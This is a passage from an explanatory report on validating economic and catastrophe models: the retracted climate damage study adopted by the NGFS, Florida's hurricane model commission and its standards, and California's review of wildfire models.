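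The NGFS's arrangements also provided little independent challenge. PIK employed the authors and belongs to the academic consortium that builds the scenarios, and Wenz had also co-written the previous damage function. Weinkle (2025), in *A Climate-Related Financial Risk Boondoggle*, argues that the affair exposed serious conflicts of interest and financial pressure. The next edition has a related problem because the ClimateWorks Foundation, which supports efforts to cut emissions, is paying for PIK's part in it, according to PIK's *NGFS VI*. None of this shows that anyone slanted the numbers, and one of the sharpest critics, Schötz, also works at PIK.

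The NGFS has since set up an independent scientific advisory committee. The committee's value will depend on whether it can delay releases or only comment on them.

### Too high or too low

The authors stand by their main conclusions that climate change does substantial economic damage, that the damage exceeds the cost of ambitious emissions cuts, and that the poorest countries suffer most. Bearpark and colleagues have not denied that the threat is serious. Hsiang objected to the size of the estimate. In a press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Top Journal Retracts Study Predicting Catastrophic Climate Toll*, he said most people had long regarded even a 20% loss by 2100 as "an insanely large number".

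EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* offers some support for Kotz and colleagues. Researchers at the institute, part of a French business school, made their own projections from data without the Uzbek error and found losses of the same sign and order of magnitude. That benchmark is useful but too loose to distinguish the original loss estimate of 19% from the 6% estimated without Uzbekistan, since the two are within a factor of ten of each other. A validator would also need to know whether the new study treats neighbouring regions as independent.

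Other critics think the losses projected by the central banks are far too low. Carbon Tracker, a think tank, cites a review by Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, in which economic papers estimated that 4°C of warming would reduce output by only 4.2% on average. It faults the economic models for leaving out the worst possibilities. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk* summarises a report that recommends the NGFS publish ranges, with a 44% to 88% loss at 3°C as an example. The DICE model estimates a 3.1% loss at the same warming.

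Those higher figures draw on expert judgement about tipping points and collapse, for which no past growth data exist. They avoid the retracted paper's particular faults but would be no easier to validate. Publishing a range is still good advice, because a supervisor who sees only "15%" may build a stress test around it. Seeing that respectable methods give anything from a few per cent to more than half would probably lead the supervisor to ask first whether the test needs a single number.

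### How fast open review worked

Public data and code made it possible to find the faults. Schötz's critique builds on the paper's posted files, and Bearpark and colleagues could rerun the regression without asking permission. Finding a problem took weeks or months, and most of the delay came afterwards.

| Date | Event | Days since publication |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2024 | *Nature* publishes the paper | 0 |
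| 8 May 2024 | Schötz submits a critique | 21 |
| 16 September 2024 | Bearpark and colleagues submit theirs | 152 |
| 5 November 2024 | Date of the NGFS's overview of the new function | 202 |
| 6 November 2024 | *Nature* posts its warning | 203 |
| 9 December 2024 | Hopper publishes | 236 |
| 6 August 2025 | *Nature* publishes Bearpark and colleagues | 476 |
| 13 August 2025 | *Nature* publishes Schötz | 483 |
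| 3 December 2025 | Retraction | 595 |

According to the submission dates Pielke gives, *Nature* already had both critiques when the NGFS adopted the function, but readers could not see either for another nine months. Some of that delay was legitimate, because a journal has to review a critique and let the authors answer it. A bank, however, can suspend a model within days if a complaint is plausible, then take months to decide whether the complaint is right. JPMorgan went back to its old VaR model just over three months after introducing the new one, though only after heavy losses.

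Open review was also incomplete. Hopper studied the function closely enough to find the problem with the lags, but apparently missed the Uzbek data. The critics chose what to examine, and nobody was responsible for making sure every part was checked.

The retraction doesn't automatically correct the work that used the paper. Other researchers had cited it 168 times by the time it was retracted, according to Retraction Watch. Many of those citations were probably passing references, but some studies may have used its numbers. A bank following SR 11-7 would have had an inventory showing which models took their inputs from which others, so its staff could have traced the error, but scientific journals have no such list.

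The NGFS promised an updated method in its next long-term scenarios, Phase VI, by the end of 2026. In its strategy, *From Principles to Practice* (July 2026), the NGFS said Phase VI would improve the assessment of physical risk. It also said it would strengthen the governance of its scenario work and consider changing the modelling framework for Phase VII. As of 19 October 2026, almost two years after the group adopted the faulty function, Phase VI was not on the NGFS list of publications.

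A bank that needs a long-term scenario before then can test its loans against both the old and the new estimates of lost output. Suppose its credit model adds 0.1 percentage points to the default rate for each 1% of lost output, and the bank would lose 40% of a defaulted loan. On $10 billion of loans, a 5% fall in output adds $20 million a year to expected losses, and a 15% fall adds $60 million. If the bank would make the same lending decisions at either figure, it can proceed without settling the dispute. Otherwise, its managers need to know that the decisions depend on a retracted estimate.

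## Florida's hurricane models: a regulator that tests models of natural hazards

In Florida, a home insurer that uses a hurricane model to justify its prices must use one that the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology has accepted. The state legislature created the commission in 1995, three years after Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers. The commission's current rules, the *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025), run to more than 380 pages, compared with 21 for SR 11-7.

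The Commission reviews catastrophe models, the kind some banks used to estimate storm damage in the Federal Reserve's climate exercise. The legislature wanted rates that are "neither excessive nor inadequate", so the Commission objects to overstated losses as much as to understated ones. Bank supervisors have generally been more tolerant of a VaR that is too high.

### From a storm to a premium

A catastrophe model estimates losses in four steps.

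1. It generates thousands of years of imaginary hurricanes, drawing their tracks, strengths and sizes from probability distributions fitted to past storms.
2. It calculates the wind at each insured property, allowing for the way forests and buildings slow the wind down.
3. A vulnerability function converts the wind speed into damage, as a share of the cost of rebuilding.
4. It applies the terms of the insurance policy, such as the deductible, to get the insured loss.

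The Commission has modellers compare weak and strong houses to see how much the building affects losses. The weak wooden house dates from 1980 and has a gable roof and no shutters. The strong one dates from 2007 and has a hip roof held down by metal straps. Suppose each would cost $300,000 to rebuild and has a $6,000 deductible, and a storm does 20% damage to the first and 5% to the second. The insurer pays $54,000 of the $60,000 damage to the weak house and $9,000 of the $15,000 damage to the strong one. Because of the deductible, the insured loss on the weak house is six times as large, although the damage is four times as large.

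Damage is also partly a legal matter. In the Commission's example, an engineer might consider a house that is 55% damaged structurally sound, while a claims adjuster treats it as a total loss because a local ordinance requires rebuilding when damage exceeds 50%.

The average annual loss is each storm's yearly rate times its loss, summed over all storms. The table uses the Commission's count of hurricanes that made landfall in Florida from 1900 to 2024 and invented losses for one large insurer.

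| Storm | Landfalls in 125 years | Rate per year | Loss per storm | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 or 2 | 43 | 0.344 | $0.2 billion | $0.07 billion |
| Category 3 | 16 | 0.128 | $1.5 billion | $0.19 billion |
| Category 4 or 5 | 16 | 0.128 | $8 billion | $1.02 billion |
| All | 75 | 0.600 | | $1.28 billion |

If the insurer covers $500 billion of property, it must charge about $2.57 a year for every $1,000 insured, or roughly $1,030 for a $400,000 home, before expenses and profit. A real model would vary the rate by location and building. About 80% of the cost comes from the 16 strongest storms, so the price depends mostly on a small part of the record.

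### Thirty-eight standards

The Commission sorts its standards into six groups, most of which have a close counterpart in SR 11-7.

| Group | Standards | Example of a requirement | Counterpart in SR 11-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 4 | Developers have suitable training and experience | Competence |
| Meteorological | 6 | Simulated winds resemble those of past Florida storms | Conceptual soundness |
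| Statistical | 6 | The model reproduces known losses without bias | Outcomes analysis, sensitivity analysis |
| Vulnerability | 4 | Damage estimates reflect features such as roof type | Conceptual soundness |
| Actuarial | 8 | Losses respond logically to changes in risk | Checks on outputs |
| Computer | 10 | Modellers track and test every change to the code | Process verification |

The computer group and the general group each gained a standard on artificial intelligence in 2025.

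The Commission requires sensitivity analysis to vary inputs together, because the common method of changing one at a time misses interactions between them. New modellers, and those whose wind equations have changed significantly, must run 100 random combinations of inputs, including the storm's central pressure, size and forward speed, for each of three hurricane strengths. The model then estimates the damage to identical $100,000 houses at 682 points in southern Florida.

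A separate uncertainty analysis measures how much the spread of results would shrink if modellers knew one input exactly. It can rank inputs differently from the sensitivity analysis. For example, a loss estimate may respond strongly to central pressure, but pressure contributes little uncertainty if it is well measured.

The main form of outcomes analysis is a comparison with insurance claims. Modellers must reproduce losses at more than two insurers, including the state-backed Citizens Property Insurance Corporation. The comparison must include Hurricanes Irma, Michael and Ian, and also Helene and Milton if data are available.

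This falls short of a back-test as SR 11-7 defined it, because modellers use the same historical storms to calibrate the model and to validate it. They must list the years used to fit each distribution and the years used to test it, so a reader can see where the two overlap. Claims are also an imperfect measure of wind damage because insurers sometimes record flood losses as wind losses, which the Commission regards as a continuing problem. In 2019 the Commission decided not to build the effects of litigation into its standards, so a model could estimate wind damage correctly and still underestimate what insurers pay.

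The Commission sets numerical limits mainly for what modellers can control. Random error from the simulation must be below 2.5% of the estimated loss in every county. In the three-storm example, a statewide estimate would need about 8,200 simulated years to reach that precision. But the storm rates come from 125 years of real data, which alone would leave a standard error of about 20%. The Commission asks only that the model be unbiased and the differences reasonable when modelled losses are compared with actual losses.

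### Inspecting secret code

Most of the models belong to companies that keep their methods secret from competitors. The Commission therefore sends a professional team to each company's offices. The team has 11 members, with at least two each in meteorology, statistics, engineering, actuarial science and computing. The state hires the members and considers conflicts of interest when choosing them.

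The team reads code and data, interviews the developers and watches the model run. The live tests are meant to stop a company from recalibrating its model just to produce the answers the Commission wants. The team spent five days reviewing Verisk's model in March and April 2025, according to the Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025). That is less time than large banks spend on a single stress-test model, but the team also studies hundreds of pages of documents beforehand.

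This is a stronger check than a bank can usually carry out alone on a supplier's secret model. Florida has one team inspect a model on behalf of every insurer that might use it, and the supplier has to cooperate if it wants to sell the model for setting rates there.

The Commission publishes each accepted model's final documentation, but outsiders still cannot check everything because it discusses trade secrets in closed meetings. Florida also pays for a public model, run from Florida International University. Under a state law, *Fla. Stat. 627.06281*, the insurance regulator can use this model to review companies' rate requests, and the Commission must judge it by the same standards as the private models. By contrast, the Federal Reserve's own stress-test models were never subject to SR 11-7 in this way.

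The professional team verifies facts and reports whether the model complies, and the Commission decides. By law the Commission has 12 members, including academics, actuaries, a consumer advocate and the head of Citizens. In November 2025 five seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer design. The state's chief financial officer appoints all five. The professional team has specialists in all three fields, but effective challenge also depends on whether the voting members can judge the team's findings.

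### A vote on every standard

The Commission votes in public on whether a model meets each standard, and it rejects the model if any vote falls short of a majority. The company can appeal. If the appeal fails, the company has to wait for the next revision of the standards, which normally comes every two years.

This gives the reviewers influence that academic peer reviewers lack. In 2007 Risk Management Solutions (RMS), now part of Moody's, withdrew a new hurricane model to adjust it after the professional team told it that the model would not meet the standards, PropertyCasualty360 (2007) reported. RMS complained that the Commission was not adapting to newer methods.

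Insurers may not adjust an accepted model's results in a rate request. The rule prevents them from adding a convenient margin, but it also stops an insurer that has found a real weakness in the model from correcting for it, as a bank could under SR 11-7. Six models passed under the 2023 standards, so an insurer has an incentive to pick the one that best supports the price it wants.

The Commission accepts models for a limited time. It is due to vote between May and July 2027 on the models in the current review, and those it accepts will lose that status on 1 November 2029 unless it accepts them again under newer standards. SR 26-2 sets no expiry date for bank models.

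Companies must also report how changes to a model affect average losses, both individually and combined. The revision of the central banks' damage study lacked such a breakdown.

If a company discovers that the model its clients are using differs from the accepted one, it must tell the Commission without delay. If the difference changes the estimated loss for any ZIP code by more than 1%, the model is suspended immediately and the company has 60 days to fix it. The Commission handles harmless updates faster. On 20 June 2025 Moody's asked it to accept a change to the software its model runs on, and the Commission (2025) replied six days later.

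### How much confidence acceptance deserves

The Commission judges each model separately, so it does not require accepted models to agree. The historical record does not settle how often strong hurricanes make landfall. If they arrive independently, 16 landfalls in 125 years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.21 a year. In the three-storm example, varying only this rate moves the average annual loss from roughly $0.85 billion to $1.9 billion. Two models' average annual losses could therefore differ by a factor of two without either model being clearly wrong, even if both predicted the same damage to every building in a given storm.

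Hurricane Ian allowed a rough comparison of the models in 2022. CoreLogic (now Cotality) estimated insured losses of $28 billion to $47 billion, and Verisk $42 billion to $57 billion. Karen Clark & Company estimated about $63 billion, and RMS $53 billion to $74 billion. Later estimates mostly fell between $50 billion and $65 billion. The Commission had accepted models from all four companies, yet the lowest and highest ranges did not overlap. Some of the gap arose because the companies treated flood damage differently. A single storm tests the wind and damage parts of a model much better than it tests the assumed frequency of storms.

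Jessica Weinkle and Roger Pielke Jr. used Florida as their main example in *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (2017). They argued that science cannot determine one true level of hurricane risk, and that modellers' choices among competing theories involve political judgements about which risks society should manage. The Commission's acceptance of a model can hide those choices. For example, Cotality announced in a 2025 press release that the Commission had "officially certified" its model for the twentieth consecutive time, which a homeowner could easily take to mean that the prices based on it are correct.

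Florida's Commission defines an accurate model as one that meets the Commission's standards, and adds that accuracy cannot necessarily mean conforming exactly to known facts. This definition is candid but circular. It defines a reliable model as one that gives statistically similar results each time, without known bias. Acceptance by the Commission is good evidence that a model's code works and that specialists find its methods defensible, but much weaker evidence that the model's estimate of average loss is within, say, 20% of the true value.

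Still, the older alternative, an insurer's own past losses, provided even less information. Only six Category 4 or 5 hurricanes struck southwest Florida between 1900 and 2024. At that rate, an insurer operating only there would have a 38% chance of seeing none in 20 years. In that case, its average annual loss would leave out the most damaging storms.

### California's wildfire models

California relied on past losses for much longer. Its rules required insurers to base the catastrophe part of home insurance prices on their average losses over at least 20 years. Under a 20-year average, an insurer that lost $2 billion to fires in one year and nothing in the other 19 could charge for losses of $100 million a year. Once the bad year dropped out of the average, it could charge nothing for wildfire, although the danger would be the same.

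In 2025 California began to let insurers use wildfire catastrophe models instead. The California Department of Insurance (2025) describes a six-month review of models from Verisk, Karen Clark & Company and Moody's. The department's Model Advisor led the review, which was open to public participation, and all three models completed it by the end of that summer. In return for using the models, insurers commit to writing more policies in areas at high risk of fire.

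*Department of Insurance Allows Insurers to Base Rates on Wildfire Models* (Torres, 2025) reports that the reviewers assessed the wildfire models against a new state checklist. As of October 2025, the models and their methods were not public. Florida at least publishes the documentation that supports its acceptance of a model.

California's review is also less independent. The department that reviewed the models also approves insurers' rates, and it needed usable models for its plan to bring insurers back to fire-prone areas. SR 11-7 warned banks against relying on validators with a stake in the result, although the department's stake does not show that its review was lenient. Florida reduces this problem by keeping the Commission separate from the regulator that approves rates.

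### Next year's climate and the climate of 2050

A home insurer can usually change its price every year, so it needs to know the risk in the current climate, which a long historical average may no longer describe. Florida lets modellers use the record since 1900 unchanged, correct it with other data, or adjust it for a changing climate. Modellers must justify an adjustment with current scientific literature and show how it changes the rate of landfalls.

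Past storms can't show whether a modest adjustment is right. Raising the rate of Category 4 and 5 hurricanes by 10% would increase the average loss in the three-storm example by 8%. But the expected number of landfalls over 125 years would rise only from 16 to 17.6, a difference that chance could easily produce.

RMS's experience shows how hard it is to test even a short forecast. In 2006 it began offering estimates based on the hurricane activity it expected over the next five years, which it thought would be above the long-term average. No hurricane then made landfall in Florida from 2006 to 2010. At the historical rate of 0.6 landfalls a year, the chance of five years in a row without one is about 5%. At a rate one third higher, it is about 2%. The quiet years were only weak evidence against the higher rate, because they were also unlikely at the historical rate.

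California's insurance department called the first wildfire model it reviewed "forward-looking" in *Reform made real* (2025). The term mainly distinguishes the model from averages of past losses. A model can use today's vegetation and buildings to simulate fires that have never happened, without projecting future warming.

A bank with a 30-year mortgage cannot reprice the loan every time the risk changes, so the climate of 2050 matters more to it than to an insurer. The Commission approves a model only for residential insurance rates in Florida. A bank that used the same model to estimate hurricane damage to Miami office buildings in 2050 would have to validate the climate adjustment and the office damage estimates itself.
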